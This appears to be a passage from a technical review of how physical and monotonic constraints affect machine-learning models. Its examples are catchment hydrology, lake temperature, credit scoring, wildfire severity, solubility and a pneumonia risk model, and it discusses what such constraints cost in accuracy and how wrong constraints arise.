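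Feng and colleagues tested versions that give the network different amounts of freedom. In the strictest, each catchment keeps the same parameters throughout. In another, the LSTM sets a new $\beta$ every day, or a new value for the parameter that controls evaporation, which may vary because, for instance, roots are more active in summer. They also tried replacing the whole runoff equation with a small network. Water balances in all of these versions, but the freer ones rely less on hydrological theory. With the soil half full, $\beta = 4$ sends only 1.25 mm of the 20 mm toward runoff, so a network that can change $\beta$ daily can strongly affect the flow.

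This flexibility can hide a bad physical model. Xia (2026), in *From hydrological laws to catchment models*, cites a study in which hybrids with deliberately damaged process models fitted the data almost as well as those with proper ones. Xia also notes that one of the most accurate hybrids of this kind averages sixteen parallel copies of HBV, and that most of its gain comes from the averaging. Xia's own model has a single structure with 35 fixed parameters per catchment and no network making daily adjustments, yet it is about as accurate as an LSTM.

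A network can also correct a physical model instead of setting its parameters. Spotorno and colleagues write the rate of change as the known physics plus a learned term:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f_{\text{known}}(x) + f_{\text{network}}(x)$$

Neural networks that correct a physical model have been used to predict the behavior of batteries. In a catchment model, such a correction could easily break the water balance. If the network adds 3 mm to the soil store, no other store loses that water. Xia's rule therefore requires every correction to act on a flow. A network may increase the seepage from soil to groundwater by 3 mm, because the soil then loses what the groundwater gains.

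### A penalty and a built-in rule in the same lake

Daw, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Physics-Guided Architecture (PGA) of Neural Networks for Quantifying Uncertainty*, compared a penalty directly with a built-in rule. Their networks predict the temperature of a lake at different depths. Light water floats on dense water, so density should never decrease with depth. A standard formula gives the density $Z$, in kilograms per cubic meter, of water at $Y$ degrees Celsius:

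$$Z = 1000\left(1 - \frac{(Y+288.9414)(Y-3.9863)^2}{508929.2\,(Y+68.12963)}\right)$$

Water is densest at about 4 °C, so temperature does not always change in the same direction with depth. In summer the coldest water is at the bottom, but under winter ice it is at the top.

*Physics-guided Neural Networks (PGNN)* (Karpatne, Watkins and colleagues, 2017) introduced the penalty. The method converts the predicted water temperatures to densities and increases the loss whenever deeper water is predicted to be less dense than the water above it. Computing the penalty requires no temperature measurements, so training can also use days without them.

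For the built-in version, Daw and colleagues ran an LSTM down through the lake from one depth to the next. At each depth $d$ it predicts only an increase in density:

$$Z_d = Z_{d-1} + \delta_d, \qquad \delta_d = \max(0,\, \cdot\,)$$

The dot stands for the preceding layers' output. A small network then has to learn to convert density to temperature, because the formula has no unique inverse. For example, water has almost the same density at 2 °C and 6 °C.

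To estimate how uncertain their predictions were, they used dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a trained network. They did this 100 times for each prediction and looked at how much the results varied. Such a range is meaningful only if the individual results are physically possible. They tested the networks on Lake Mendota in Wisconsin and Falling Creek Reservoir in Virginia, in later years than the training data:

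| Network | Mendota: violation rate | Mendota: error | Falling Creek: violation rate | Falling Creek: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 32% | 2.25 °C | 28% | 2.96 °C |
| Penalty | 34% | 2.30 °C | 27% | 2.84 °C |
| Built-in rule | 1% | 2.09 °C | 0% | 2.19 °C |

The violation rate is the share of pairs of neighboring depths in which the deeper water was lighter, and the errors are root-mean-square errors of the individual dropout results. The penalty barely changed the violation rate. It only pushes the weights toward values that respect the rule, and dropout disturbs those values. In the built-in version, dropout can change the size of $\delta_d$, but the final $\max(0,\cdot)$ still prevents it from being negative.

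The 1% on Lake Mendota probably comes from the last step. Only the density is guaranteed to increase with depth, and the small network that converts it to temperature can reintroduce a violation. So the rule is a hard constraint on density, an intermediate quantity, but not on the temperature that a lake manager would use.

The comparison also puts the penalized network at a disadvantage, because it doesn't show how often that network breaks the rule with dropout turned off. Averaging the 100 results removed many of the violations, but 12% remained for the penalized network on Mendota and 8% on Falling Creek. After averaging, the network with the built-in rule was no longer more accurate on Mendota, where all three networks had errors of about 1.6 °C. It was still more accurate on Falling Creek, which had about a fifth as many measurements, with an error of 1.88 °C against 2.12 °C for the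 penalized network. This is consistent with the idea that built-in knowledge helps most when data are scarce, although two lakes are not much evidence.

In October 2026, *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* extended the argument from lakes to risk scores, such as those that lenders use. A higher exposure at any past date, such as a larger share of a credit limit in use, must never lower the score. The network's memory holds only two numbers, the highest value so far and an average weighted toward recent values. If a borrower uses 20%, 90% and then 40% of the limit, the highest value is 90%, and raising any of the three figures cannot lower either number. The rest of the network is also monotonic, so the rule holds for every dropout result, while networks trained with a penalty still broke it. The tests used only artificial data, and such a simple memory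 misses some patterns, such as the longest unbroken run of high values. Recovering that pattern required adding another monotonic quantity to the memory.

### What a balanced budget leaves open

Conservation fixes the total amount of water but not where it goes, so a mass-conserving network can still break the rule that more rain never lowers the flow. Suppose the example of the mass-conserving LSTM had 30 mm of rain instead of 20 mm. The output gate depends on rain, so the fraction released from the soil could drop from 25% to 10%. The predicted flow would then fall from 17 mm to 10.6 mm, even though the water budget would still balance exactly.

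The trash cell could also hide a leak like the one in the catchment model described at the start. Hoedt and colleagues tried a version with a separate output for lost water, and that output followed the yearly cycle expected of evaporation. They dropped this version because it didn't significantly improve the flow predictions.

Xia adds a second law to rule out some of these errors. Water must flow from a higher to a lower potential (roughly, downhill or from wetter to drier soil):

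$$q_{ij} = L_{ij}\,(H_i - H_j), \qquad L_{ij} \ge 0$$

Here $q_{ij}$ is the flow from store $i$ to store $j$, $H$ is the potential and $L_{ij}$ measures how easily water passes between them. For small volumes of soil, this prevents water from flowing toward higher potential, which conservation alone would allow. But $L_{ij}$ still has to come from assumptions and data, so a model can still predict that a hillside drains in a day when it really takes a month.

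A hybrid can make the same mistake, but its stores and flows represent named physical quantities, so a hydrologist can compare them with other evidence. Feng and colleagues compared a hybrid's evaporation, and the share of its streamflow that came from groundwater, with independent estimates. Both agreed reasonably well, although the model had been trained only on streamflow.

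## What constraints cost in accuracy

A modeler can measure how much a constraint reduces accuracy by training the same model with and without it and comparing the test scores. Published losses range from nothing to most of a model's skill. Much of that range has little to do with the constraint itself, because the loss also depends on which other inputs the model has and how the modeler chooses the test data.

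### Monotonic rules in credit scoring

Lenders have reason to want monotonic rules because they may have to justify a decision to a customer or a supervisor, and it is hard to defend a model that sometimes predicts less risk after another missed payment. Koklev (2025), in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?*, measured how much accuracy models lose under such rules on five public datasets, four about borrowers and one about Polish companies.

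Koklev trained XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost with and without the rules. Both versions used the same training and test cases and the same search grid of up to 625 settings. One score was AUC, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Another was the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a default, 0 otherwise), so lower is better. The ranges below cover the three libraries, as percentages of the unconstrained model's score. A negative number means the constrained model did better.

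| Dataset | Training cases | Inputs with a rule | Loss in AUC | Rise in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish Bankruptcy | 7,352 | 41 of 64 | 2.0% to 2.9% | 12.7% to 13.0% |
| Taiwan Credit | 21,000 | 9 of 23 | 0.8% to 1.2% | 0.3% to 0.8% |
| German Credit | 700 | 4 of 20 | −0.5% to 1.1% | −0.7% to 1.9% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 105,000 | 6 of 10 | 0.1% to 0.2% | 0.1% to 0.5% |
| Lending Club | 829,347 | 3 of 8 | 0.0% to 0.1% | −0.2% to 0.1% |

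Koklev resampled the test cases 1,000 times to see how much each of the 15 losses in AUC depended on them. Ten losses were distinguishable from zero, but none of these were on German Credit, which had only 300 test cases. Resampling the test cases can't show how much the losses would change with different training cases, because Koklev split each dataset only once. Lending Club was the only dataset where the test loans came from later years than the training loans. The other four datasets were split randomly, so their tests were in-distribution.

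The size of the loss on the Polish data depends heavily on the score used. AUC fell by 2.9%, but guessing already earns an AUC of 0.5. If the unconstrained model had an AUC of 0.90, for instance, the loss would be 0.026, or 6.5% of its advantage over guessing. AUC also penalizes false alarms only lightly when defaults are rare. About 148 of the 3,151 Polish companies in the test went bankrupt. Suppose a model flags 100 of them and 50 healthy companies, while a constrained version flags the same 100 and 100 healthy ones. The share of correct flags drops from 67% to 50%, although the extra false alarms affect under 2% of healthy companies. The area under the precision–recall curve, which is based on that share, fell by 14% to 16% in Koklev's test.

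Koklev suggests that rules reduce accuracy most when there are many of them and little data. That fits the Polish result, but five datasets are too few to separate the possible causes. Give Me Some Credit had rules on 60% of its inputs, almost the same share as the Polish data, yet they barely reduced accuracy. German Credit had by far the least data, and its rules also reduced accuracy only slightly. Some of the 41 Polish rules may also be wrong when the other financial ratios are held fixed. The loss can be much larger outside credit scoring. Adding constraints to Kumar's earthquake model lowered its accuracy from 82.5% to 69.3%.

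### Why a rule can't cost more than the input is worth

Kriuk (2026), in *The Cost of a Physics Prior Is Bounded by the Ablation Gap*, compares two losses in test score, one from imposing a rule on the model and the other from removing the constrained inputs altogether. The second loss is called the ablation gap. Researchers often compute it to see how useful an input is, but they rarely compare it with the loss from imposing a rule.

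Let $\mathcal{H}$ be all the models that the software could build from the available inputs. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be those that obey the monotonic rule, and $\mathcal{A}$ those that ignore the constrained inputs. Write $F^*$ for the best score that any model in a set can reach. The proof takes three lines:

1. If a model ignores an input, its prediction stays the same as that input rises, so it never falls. Every model in $\mathcal{A}$ therefore obeys the rule, and $\mathcal{A} \subseteq \mathcal{C} \subseteq \mathcal{H}$.
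2. The best score in a larger set is at least as good as the best in a smaller one, so $F^*(\mathcal{A}) \le F^*(\mathcal{C}) \le F^*(\mathcal{H})$.
3. Subtracting each term from $F^*(\mathcal{H})$ gives

$$0 \;\le\; \underbrace{F^*(\mathcal{H}) - F^*(\mathcal{C})}_{\text{price}} \;\le\; \underbrace{F^*(\mathcal{H}) - F^*(\mathcal{A})}_{\text{ablation gap}}$$

At worst, a monotonic rule makes the model stop using the input. This holds for any score, whether the rule is true or false, because a prediction that stays constant as the input changes satisfies a monotonic rule in either direction.

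The six storms on rock and sand show how this works. Here are the smallest total squared errors a model can reach, with and without the rule that runoff never falls as rain increases:

| Inputs | No rule | With the rule | Rain removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain only | 0 | 396.8 | 399.5 |
| Rain and ground type | 0 | 0 | 146 |

When rain is the only input, the rule reduces accuracy by 396.8 out of a possible 399.5, removing almost all the benefit of using rain. Adding ground type as an input prevents this loss. Using latitude as a proxy for ground type would also prevent it, but that model would fail on a sandy catchment in the north.

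The rule in the first row of the table is true, and it increases error so much only because the model lacks the input that would explain the exceptions. The false rule that runoff never rises with rain would have increased the same model's error by only 146. Kriuk therefore goes too far in treating an increase close to the ablation gap as evidence against the physics.

### The wildfire test

Kriuk tested this on 26,681 records of fires in Eurasia. The models are gradient-boosted trees that sort each fire into one of three classes, ordered by severity: controlled burn, uncontrolled burn and wildfire. Their inputs are temperature, humidity, wind and precipitation, plus latitude and longitude in some versions. The weather inputs have hard monotonic constraints, and the coordinates have none.

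A model that labeled every record "wildfire" would be right 89% of the time. Kriuk therefore used macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for the three classes. The F1 score for a class combines the share of its fires that the model labels correctly with the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct. Each class has equal weight, so the 333 controlled burns count as much as the 23,637 wildfires. Labeling every record "wildfire" gives a macro-F1 of 0.313.

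With a random split between training and test data, the scores were as follows (the last two columns come from unrounded scores):

| Coordinates available? | No rule | With the rule | Weather removed | Price | Ablation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.832 | 0.784 | 0.703 | 0.047 | 0.129 |
| No | 0.736 | 0.389 | 0.313 | 0.347 | 0.423 |

The same rule reduces accuracy about seven times as much when the model has no coordinates. Kriuk estimated the rule's directions from the training data, but textbook directions gave similar drops, 0.050 with coordinates and 0.352 without. Latitude and longitude are proxy inputs, so a model that can't use the weather freely can rely on location instead. The constrained weather-only model barely beat the constant answer and identified essentially none of the controlled burns.

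Because coordinates improve the score, a researcher might naturally run only the first comparison and report that the physics barely reduces accuracy. But 0.347 isn't a clean measure of the physics' effect either. In a random split, many test fires have neighbors in the training data that burned in almost the same weather. A flexible model can probably recognize some of these neighbors by their particular combination of temperature, humidity, wind and precipitation. Recognizing them takes a function with many arbitrary ups and downs, which the rule removes. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore be skill the model would never have had in a new region.

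Kriuk also checked how often the unconstrained model broke the textbook rules. When the model had coordinates, a small change in one weather input moved the prediction the wrong way about 48% of the time, which is close to chance. Enforcing the rules still lowered the score by only 0.050. When location already explains most of the outcome, a model can get the direction of a small weather effect wrong half the time and still score almost as well.

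### Spatial blocking and the noise floor

Spatial blocking keeps neighbors apart by assigning whole geographic blocks to either training or test data. Kriuk repeated the experiment with blocks of different sizes, where 2° is about 220 km from north to south. These are the results with coordinates available:

| Split | No rule | Coordinates alone | Ablation gap | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.832 | 0.703 | 0.129 | 0.047 |
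| 1° blocks | 0.653 | 0.559 | 0.094 | 0.046 |
| 2° blocks | 0.603 | 0.560 | 0.043 | 0.018 |
| 5° blocks | 0.585 | 0.567 | 0.018 | 0.023 |
| 10° blocks | 0.522 | 0.517 | 0.005 | −0.014 |

As the blocks grow from 1° to 10°, the score from coordinates alone hardly changes while the full model gets steadily worse, so the gap between them narrows. What the model learns about weather in one region seems to transfer poorly to another. As the weather inputs become less useful, any rule about them matters less, and the accuracy lost by imposing it shrinks whether or not the rule is right. Two studies could therefore report very different accuracy losses for the same rule on the same data just because they used different block sizes.

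The last two rows do not fit the theorem. With 5° blocks, the constraint reduces accuracy by more than the ablation gap, and with 10° blocks it improves accuracy. This can happen because the theorem is about the best possible model in each set, and training finds only a fairly good one.

Kriuk uses such contradictions to estimate the smallest difference the experiment can detect. Across all runs, there were 318 pairs in which one model could represent everything the other could, and so should have scored at least as well. In 18 of them it scored worse, by up to 0.022. Kriuk takes 0.022 as a noise floor and does not interpret smaller losses in accuracy. This excludes both losses for the four weather rules under 2° blocks when coordinates are available (0.018, or 0.014 with textbook directions). With 5° and 10° blocks, even the ablation gap (the difference in score between unconstrained models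 with and without the weather inputs) is below the floor, so no rule on those inputs could have caused a measurable loss. Kriuk recommends measuring this gap first, since it takes only two unconstrained models.

A more restricted model can score better by luck or because it overfits less, which is the benefit Karpatne and colleagues expect from scientific knowledge. Kriuk acknowledges that the noise floor doesn't distinguish between the two, so a small but real gain from a constraint would count as noise.

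All of Kriuk's runs used one random seed, and Kriuk expects that using more would raise the floor. The nine configurations vary the blocks, inputs and classes, but all use the same collection of fires, and three gave identical results. So 0.022 applies only to this model, score and dataset, and can't be used to judge whether a loss of accuracy is small elsewhere.

The theorem itself still applies, and it helps interpret Koklev's results. The near-zero loss of accuracy on Lending Club could mean that the rules were right or that the other inputs made the constrained ones redundant. When Koklev deliberately reversed the rules, AUC fell by 9.7%. No monotonic rule can reduce accuracy by more than the ablation gap, so the gap must be roughly 9.7% or more. The constrained inputs therefore did improve accuracy, and the correct rules preserved nearly all of that improvement.

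### How far the ceiling reaches

The one condition in Kriuk's proof is that a model that ignores the constrained inputs must satisfy the constraint. Monotonic rules and limits on how steeply a prediction may change meet this condition, as do some physical constraints. In the lake models of Daw and colleagues, for example, density must not decrease with depth. A model that ignores depth predicts the same temperature, and therefore the same density, at every depth. This satisfies the rule, so the ceiling applies.

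Unlike a monotonic rule, conservation of mass can add more error than the input removes. In the mountain catchment, the gauges record 800 mm of rain and snow a year, but 850 mm leaves as streamflow. If these totals are the same every year, a model that ignores precipitation can predict 850 mm each year and be exactly right, so the ablation gap for annual flow is zero. A model that conserves the recorded water will be at least 50 mm too low.

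The proof fails because the model that ignores precipitation breaks the water balance. It would predict 850 mm of flow even in a year without rain or snow, and if such years continued, the total would eventually exceed all the water the catchment had received. The mass-conserving LSTM of Hoedt and colleagues can ignore precipitation only by sending all of it to the trash cell and predicting no flow. On a river whose flow has a standard deviation equal to its mean, that prediction would have an NSE of −1. This still gives an upper bound on the lost accuracy, but the bound is too high to be useful.

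Kriuk extends the theorem to soft constraints whose penalty is zero for every model that ignores the constrained inputs, and presents this as relevant to most physics-informed work. But penalties for breaking an equation generally don't meet this condition. In the convection equation, for example, a model that ignores time can match the starting pattern $\sin(x)$, but it is penalized for leaving a residual of $\beta\cos(x)$. Among models that ignore time, only those that predict a constant avoid the penalty. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a heavily weighted penalty reducing accuracy by more than the constrained inputs improve it, particularly if the equation is slightly wrong for the system.

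### What conservation of mass costs

Theory gives no useful upper limit on how much accuracy a model loses by enforcing conservation, so the loss has to be measured in experiments. The mass-conserving LSTM is well suited to this because an ordinary LSTM can serve as the unconstrained version, although the two networks differ in more than conservation.

Hoedt and colleagues trained ten copies each of a mass-conserving network and an ordinary one on 447 catchments in the United States, then tested each group's combined predictions on the same catchments in other years. The median NSE was 0.763 for the ordinary network and 0.744 for the mass-conserving one, so the constraint lowered the median by about 0.02. The best traditional model in the comparison scored 0.676.

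Both networks underestimated the highest 2% of flows, typically by 14.7% with mass conservation and 15.7% without. The difference is small but statistically significant, and a flood forecaster might care about it more than about the NSE.

Hoedt and colleagues also disabled conservation in one part of their network at a time, on five catchments, and the predictions got worse each time. They got worst when the matrix that moves water between cells no longer conserved it. This is evidence that the parts of this network depend on one another, but not that conservation improves predictions in general, since the ordinary LSTM had the higher NSE in the main test.

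The hydrologist Keith Beven suggested in 2020 that requiring models to conserve water might be harmful when recorded rain and flow don't balance, and that this might explain why deep learning outperforms traditional models, nearly all of which conserve water. Frame and colleagues tested the idea in their 2023 paper with two rainfall datasets, Daymet and NLDAS. The datasets give different rainfall amounts, especially in the eastern United States, so at least one must be wrong.

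They ran three models with each dataset: an ordinary LSTM, the mass-conserving LSTM, and SAC-SMA, a traditional conceptual model that conserves water. They trained each network on all 531 catchments together but fitted SAC-SMA to each catchment separately. These are the median NSE scores on ten other years, for the 530 catchments with complete records:

| Rainfall data | LSTM | Mass-conserving LSTM | SAC-SMA |
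|---|---|---|---|
| Daymet | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| NLDAS | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.67 |

The mass-conserving LSTM did almost as well as the ordinary LSTM, so forcing the budget to balance explains little of why SAC-SMA, a traditional model, did worse. With Daymet data, conservation accounts for about 0.01 of the 0.12 difference between the LSTM and SAC-SMA, and with NLDAS data it accounts for none of the 0.07 difference. Most of the difference must come from the other equations in SAC-SMA, which fits Nearing and colleagues' complaint about traditional models.

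Frame and colleagues also conclude that conservation generally harms predictions, but their evidence for this is weaker. The difference of 0.01 is within the margin of error. On another common streamflow score, the Kling–Gupta efficiency, the ordinary LSTM scored better in 323 catchments with Daymet data and the mass-conserving one in 208. With NLDAS data, the ordinary LSTM scored better in 249 and the mass-conserving one in 282.

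Their clearest sign of harm comes from mutual information, which measures how much a prediction reduces uncertainty about the actual flow. Unlike the NSE, it doesn't penalize consistent overprediction or underprediction. With Daymet, mutual information was 0.40 for the LSTM, 0.37 for the mass-conserving LSTM and 0.33 for SAC-SMA. With NLDAS, it was 0.39, 0.37 and 0.34. By this measure, conservation accounts for about 40% of the difference between the LSTM and SAC-SMA, which is hard to call a small fraction, though rounding makes the figure rough.

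SAC-SMA predicted far too much flow in the east when it used Daymet rainfall data, which suggests that Daymet overestimates rain there. Yet both LSTMs did better with Daymet than with NLDAS. Frame and colleagues infer that the networks learned to correct the error, and that Daymet is otherwise the more informative dataset.

The mass-conserving LSTM could make this correction only because Daymet's error was a surplus, which the trash cell can absorb. The experiment therefore probably underestimates how much strict conservation reduces accuracy in places like the mountain catchment, where the records contain too little water.

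### Relaxing the law

*A Mass Conservation Relaxed (MCR) LSTM Model for Streamflow Simulation Across CONUS* introduced a version of the network that can also add water beyond the recorded precipitation. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mass-Conserving Deep Learning for Distributed Hydrologic Modeling*, compared all three networks on a snow-fed watershed in Colorado. They trained them first on that watershed alone and then on 532 watersheds together, and tested them on ten later years:

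| Training data | LSTM | Mass-conserving LSTM | Relaxed version |
|---|---|---|---|
| One watershed | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| 532 watersheds | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

Strict conservation lowers accuracy by 0.05 in the first row and raises it by 0.04 in the second. This does not necessarily contradict the idea that built-in knowledge helps most when data are scarce, because the networks in the first row also received different inputs. For each prediction, the ordinary LSTM received the previous 180 days of weather, while the two others received only 60 days and started with empty water stores. In this watershed the river peaks in May and June, when the winter's snow melts. A network that starts empty in April has no water stored from January's snowfall, so it cannot release that water in June without violating conservation. In the second row, every network received a full year of weather.

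*Role of the water balance constraint in the long short-term memory network* supports the usual expectation. It compares networks with and without the constraint, each trained on a single catchment with one to 15 years of data. Conservation made the networks much less sensitive to the amount of data, and with three years of data it made the results more stable across random starting weights in 85% of catchments. A referee objected that LSTMs work best when trained on many catchments at once, so the ordinary networks in this comparison were probably weaker than they needed to be. Conservation may still help when data come from only one catchment, but this result doesn't show that it would improve the best available LSTM.

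When relaxing conservation improves a model's score, the cause may be a process missing from the model rather than the conservation law itself. *Towards CONUS-Wide ML-Augmented Conceptually-Interpretable Modeling of Catchment-Scale Precipitation-Storage-Runoff Dynamics* (2025) relaxed conservation in a very simple catchment model that did not treat snow separately. The predictions improved mainly in their timing, and in snowy catchments the relaxed model mostly added water. This water probably compensated for snowmelt, which the model could not represent because it had no way to store snow. If so, adding a snowpack to the model would have been a better fix than relaxing conservation.

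## How constraints are chosen, and what a wrong one does

Modelers take constraints from theory, earlier studies, expert judgment or the training data, and a constraint from any of these sources can be wrong. Laws from theory often hold only under certain conditions. An effect that had the same direction in many earlier studies may reverse in a model with different inputs. Experts can state rules that nobody has published, but a rule that suits one site may fail at another, as Kumar warns about the earthquake thresholds. Modelers can always get a direction from the training data, but it may reflect a false relationship that they wanted to keep out.

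### Choosing the signs

A monotonic rule needs only a sign, which is positive if the prediction should rise with the input and negative if it should fall. Koklev chose the signs for the credit models by four principles:

1. Economic reasoning has to support the rule. For example, borrowers with more debt relative to their income have less room to repay.
2. Earlier research on credit risk should agree.
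3. Any evidence from the data must come from the training cases alone.
4. Larger numbers in the data must mean what the rule assumes.

The last check is easy to forget. Suppose a column records months of late payment from 0 to 8 and uses 9 for "unknown". A rule that predicted risk must rise with this value would then treat borrowers with unknown histories as the riskiest.

Koklev left an input unconstrained if the evidence was mixed. Age is a typical case, since risk may fall through early adulthood and rise again later. Koklev recommends first training a model without rules and plotting how its predictions change with each input, both on average and for individual borrowers. If a curve clearly reverses direction, that is a reason to leave the rule out. These plots can mislead when inputs are correlated, because they can include predictions for combinations of values that never occur together.

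### Reversing every sign

To check the chosen signs, Koklev trained XGBoost again with all of them reversed. These are the losses in AUC compared with a model without rules:

| Dataset | Chosen signs | Reversed signs |
|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.2% | 21.2% |
| Lending Club | 0.1% | 9.7% |
| Taiwan Credit | 0.8% | 5.6% |
| Polish Bankruptcy | 2.3% | about 4% |
| German Credit | 1.1% | 2.5% |

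The average loss was 0.9% with the chosen signs and 8.6% with the reversed ones. A loss of 21.2% would lower an AUC of 0.85 to 0.67, removing about half of the model's advantage over guessing. The chosen signs are therefore clearly better than the reversed ones on the first three datasets.

The Polish result is less reassuring. Koklev suggests reconsidering any set of rules that reduces performance about as much as its reverse does, and the 41 Polish rules come close to that. Koklev attributes this to the dataset, where adding constraints in either direction lowers performance considerably, but some of the signs could also be wrong. On German Credit, with only 300 test cases, even the loss from reversed signs was indistinguishable from zero, so a lender with that little data could not use this test to tell right signs from wrong ones.

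The test can also miss a single wrong rule because it reverses all the signs together. If five of six rules are right and important, reversing all six will make the model much worse even if the sixth was originally wrong. Reversing one sign at a time would be more informative, although a proxy input could still hide the effect.

### Estimating signs from the training data

Kriuk compared textbook signs for the wildfire model with signs estimated from data. Under the textbook signs, severity rises with temperature and wind and falls with humidity and precipitation. Kriuk used cross-validation, which divides the data into five parts and trains five models, each on four parts, then tests each model on the remaining part. Dividing the data in three ways gave 15 training sets, or folds.

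In each fold, Kriuk trained a model without rules and changed one weather input slightly in every case, leaving the other inputs alone. The average effect on the prediction is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[f(x_{ij}+h,\,x_{i,-j}) - f(x_{ij}-h,\,x_{i,-j})\big]$$

where $x_{ij}$ is the value of input $j$ in case $i$, $x_{i,-j}$ stands for that case's other inputs, and $h$ is a small step. The sign of this average became the rule for that fold.

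All four signs matched the textbook in only 9 of the 15 folds. Temperature and humidity matched in every fold and wind in 14, but precipitation appeared to make fires more severe in six. Kriuk also resampled the data to see how certain each sign was, and only 13 of the 60 estimates were distinguishable from zero, including just two of the 15 for precipitation. Most of the estimates were therefore too uncertain to confirm or contradict the textbook.

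The estimated sign for precipitation also depended on how finely the data classified the fires. When Kriuk split the wildfire class into forest fires and natural fires, precipitation had the textbook sign in all 15 folds, and its average effect was about 40 times as large as before the split. Test scores could not be used to choose between the textbook signs and the estimated ones, because with coordinates available, models using either set scored within 0.004 of each other, far less than the noise floor of 0.022.

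Kriuk estimated the signs inside each training fold to avoid leaking information about the answers from the test cases. If the test cases help to decide a sign, the rule will partly follow chance patterns in those particular fires, and the test score will be too high. With four inputs, there are 16 possible combinations of signs. If all 16 are equally good and their test scores have independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.01, a modeler who picks the best-scoring combination will overstate its accuracy by about 0.018 on average. Kriuk's design prevents this leak but doesn't show how large it would have been.

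An estimated sign can be wrong even when the test data are kept separate. A rule estimated from the training data can smooth out noise, but it adds no outside knowledge. If rain is the only input for the six storms on rock and sand, the estimated rule will be that rain reduces runoff.

### A rule that holds in only one regime

Ramani, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *DISSOLVR*, took their rule from theory. They use CatBoost to predict how much of a compound dissolves in water or another solvent, and require predicted solubility to rise with temperature. The theory is the van 't Hoff relation:

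$$\ln S = -\frac{\Delta H}{RT} + C, \qquad \frac{d\ln S}{dT} = \frac{\Delta H}{RT^2}$$

$S$ is solubility, $T$ is absolute temperature, $R$ is the gas constant, $C$ is another constant, and $\Delta H$ is the heat absorbed when one mole of the compound dissolves. Since $RT^2$ is always positive, solubility rises with temperature only if dissolving absorbs heat. If $\Delta H$ is 20 kJ per mole, warming from 25 °C to 45 °C raises solubility by 66%. If dissolving releases the same amount of heat, the same warming lowers solubility by 40%.

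Ramani and colleagues found that the rule held for more than 96% of the pairs of compound and solvent in their data. Cerium sulfate is an exception, because it becomes less soluble in warmer water. For such a compound, a model that obeys the rule can do no better than predict the same solubility at every temperature, and the user can't tell from its output that the rule is wrong. The 96% is also specific to their data, which consist mostly of small organic molecules. They don't claim that the model works for inorganic salts.

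Predicted solubility could still fall as the solution warms, because their constraint also leaves out 24 inputs that change with temperature. These inputs describe how the compound and the solvent interact, and the model divides them by temperature. The model also receives temperature itself in three forms ($T$, $1/T$ and $T$ divided by the compound's estimated melting point), each with a rule in the matching direction.

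When a rule holds only in some regimes, one option is to apply it only there, for instance by training a separate model for compounds known to release heat. Another is to state the rule for a quantity that behaves the same way in every regime, as Daw and colleagues did for lakes by constraining density instead of temperature.

### A rule that is true of nature but not of the records

*Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* describes how researchers found that the pneumonia model mentioned earlier had wrongly learned that asthma lowers risk. They had trained several models on the same patients. The neural network was more accurate than a model made of simple rules, but people could read the rules, including the one about asthma.

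The doctors the researchers consulted thought the pattern in the data was probably real. People with asthma may notice breathing trouble sooner and seek help earlier, and they also receive prompt hospital treatment, perhaps in intensive care.

Suppose a modeler now adds a rule that asthma never lowers the predicted risk. Take 1,000 invented patients, of whom 100 have asthma. Of the asthmatic patients, 5% die with the intensive care they usually receive, and 20% would die without it. Of the other patients, 11% die. If asthma is the only input, the best fit that obeys the rule gives everyone the same risk, 10.4%.

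Whether this is an improvement depends on the purpose. A hospital forecasting deaths under its current care should expect five among the 100 asthmatic patients. The unconstrained model predicts five, while the constrained model predicts about ten. But a hospital deciding who can safely wait needs to know the risk without intensive care, which is 20%. The constrained model is safer for that purpose because it no longer ranks asthmatic patients as the least urgent. It still underestimates their risk by almost half, because the rule only prevents asthma from lowering the predicted risk, and fitting the model to the data then sets the effect of asthma to zero.

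Other inputs could undo even this. If inhaler use is also an input, the model can predict a lower risk for patients who use one and still satisfy the rule about asthma.

In principle, it would be better to add the care each patient received as an input, since the model could then compare patients who had the same care. But if nearly every asthmatic patient went to intensive care, the records contain almost nobody to compare them with. Caruana (2017) points out that collecting the missing data would be unethical, since a hospital would have to withhold care from high-risk patients. The size of the effect therefore has to come from medical knowledge. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Koch and colleagues (2015) argue that people in fields like health care need to be able to understand and edit learned models. With a readable model, a doctor can replace the asthma effect with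 a more plausible one.

Caruana worried more that a neural network could contain other bad patterns that the simple rules had not revealed, and a constraint on asthma would not correct those.

### When another input carries part of the effect

In the pneumonia records, intensive care is a mediator because asthma affects the care a patient receives, and that care affects survival. Asthma raises the risk of death if care stays the same, but its total effect in the records is to lower that risk. Conversely, a rule can be true of the total effect but false once the model has the mediator as an input.

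For example, suppose that snow melts faster in warmer spring weeks, but warmth also increases evaporation. Let $T$ be the week's average temperature in °C, $M$ the snowmelt in millimeters and $Q$ the river's flow in millimeters:

$$M = 3T, \qquad Q = 10 + M - T$$

Substituting the first equation into the second gives $Q = 10 + 2T$, so a hydrologist who notices that warmer spring weeks bring more flow is right. A rule requiring predicted flow to rise with temperature suits a model whose only input is temperature.

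If the modeler adds snowmelt as an input, the rule becomes false. A monotonic constraint holds the other inputs fixed, and with snowmelt fixed, each extra degree lowers the flow by 1 mm. The constrained model can still fit every week in which $M = 3T$ by ignoring temperature and predicting $Q = 10 + \tfrac{2}{3}M$. At 6 °C it correctly predicts 22 mm. But in a week at 6 °C after the snow has gone, it predicts 10 mm when the true flow is only 4 mm. A test on snowy weeks would not reveal this error. If the training data included weeks without snow, an unconstrained model could learn the true relationship, but the constrained model could not fit both kinds of week.

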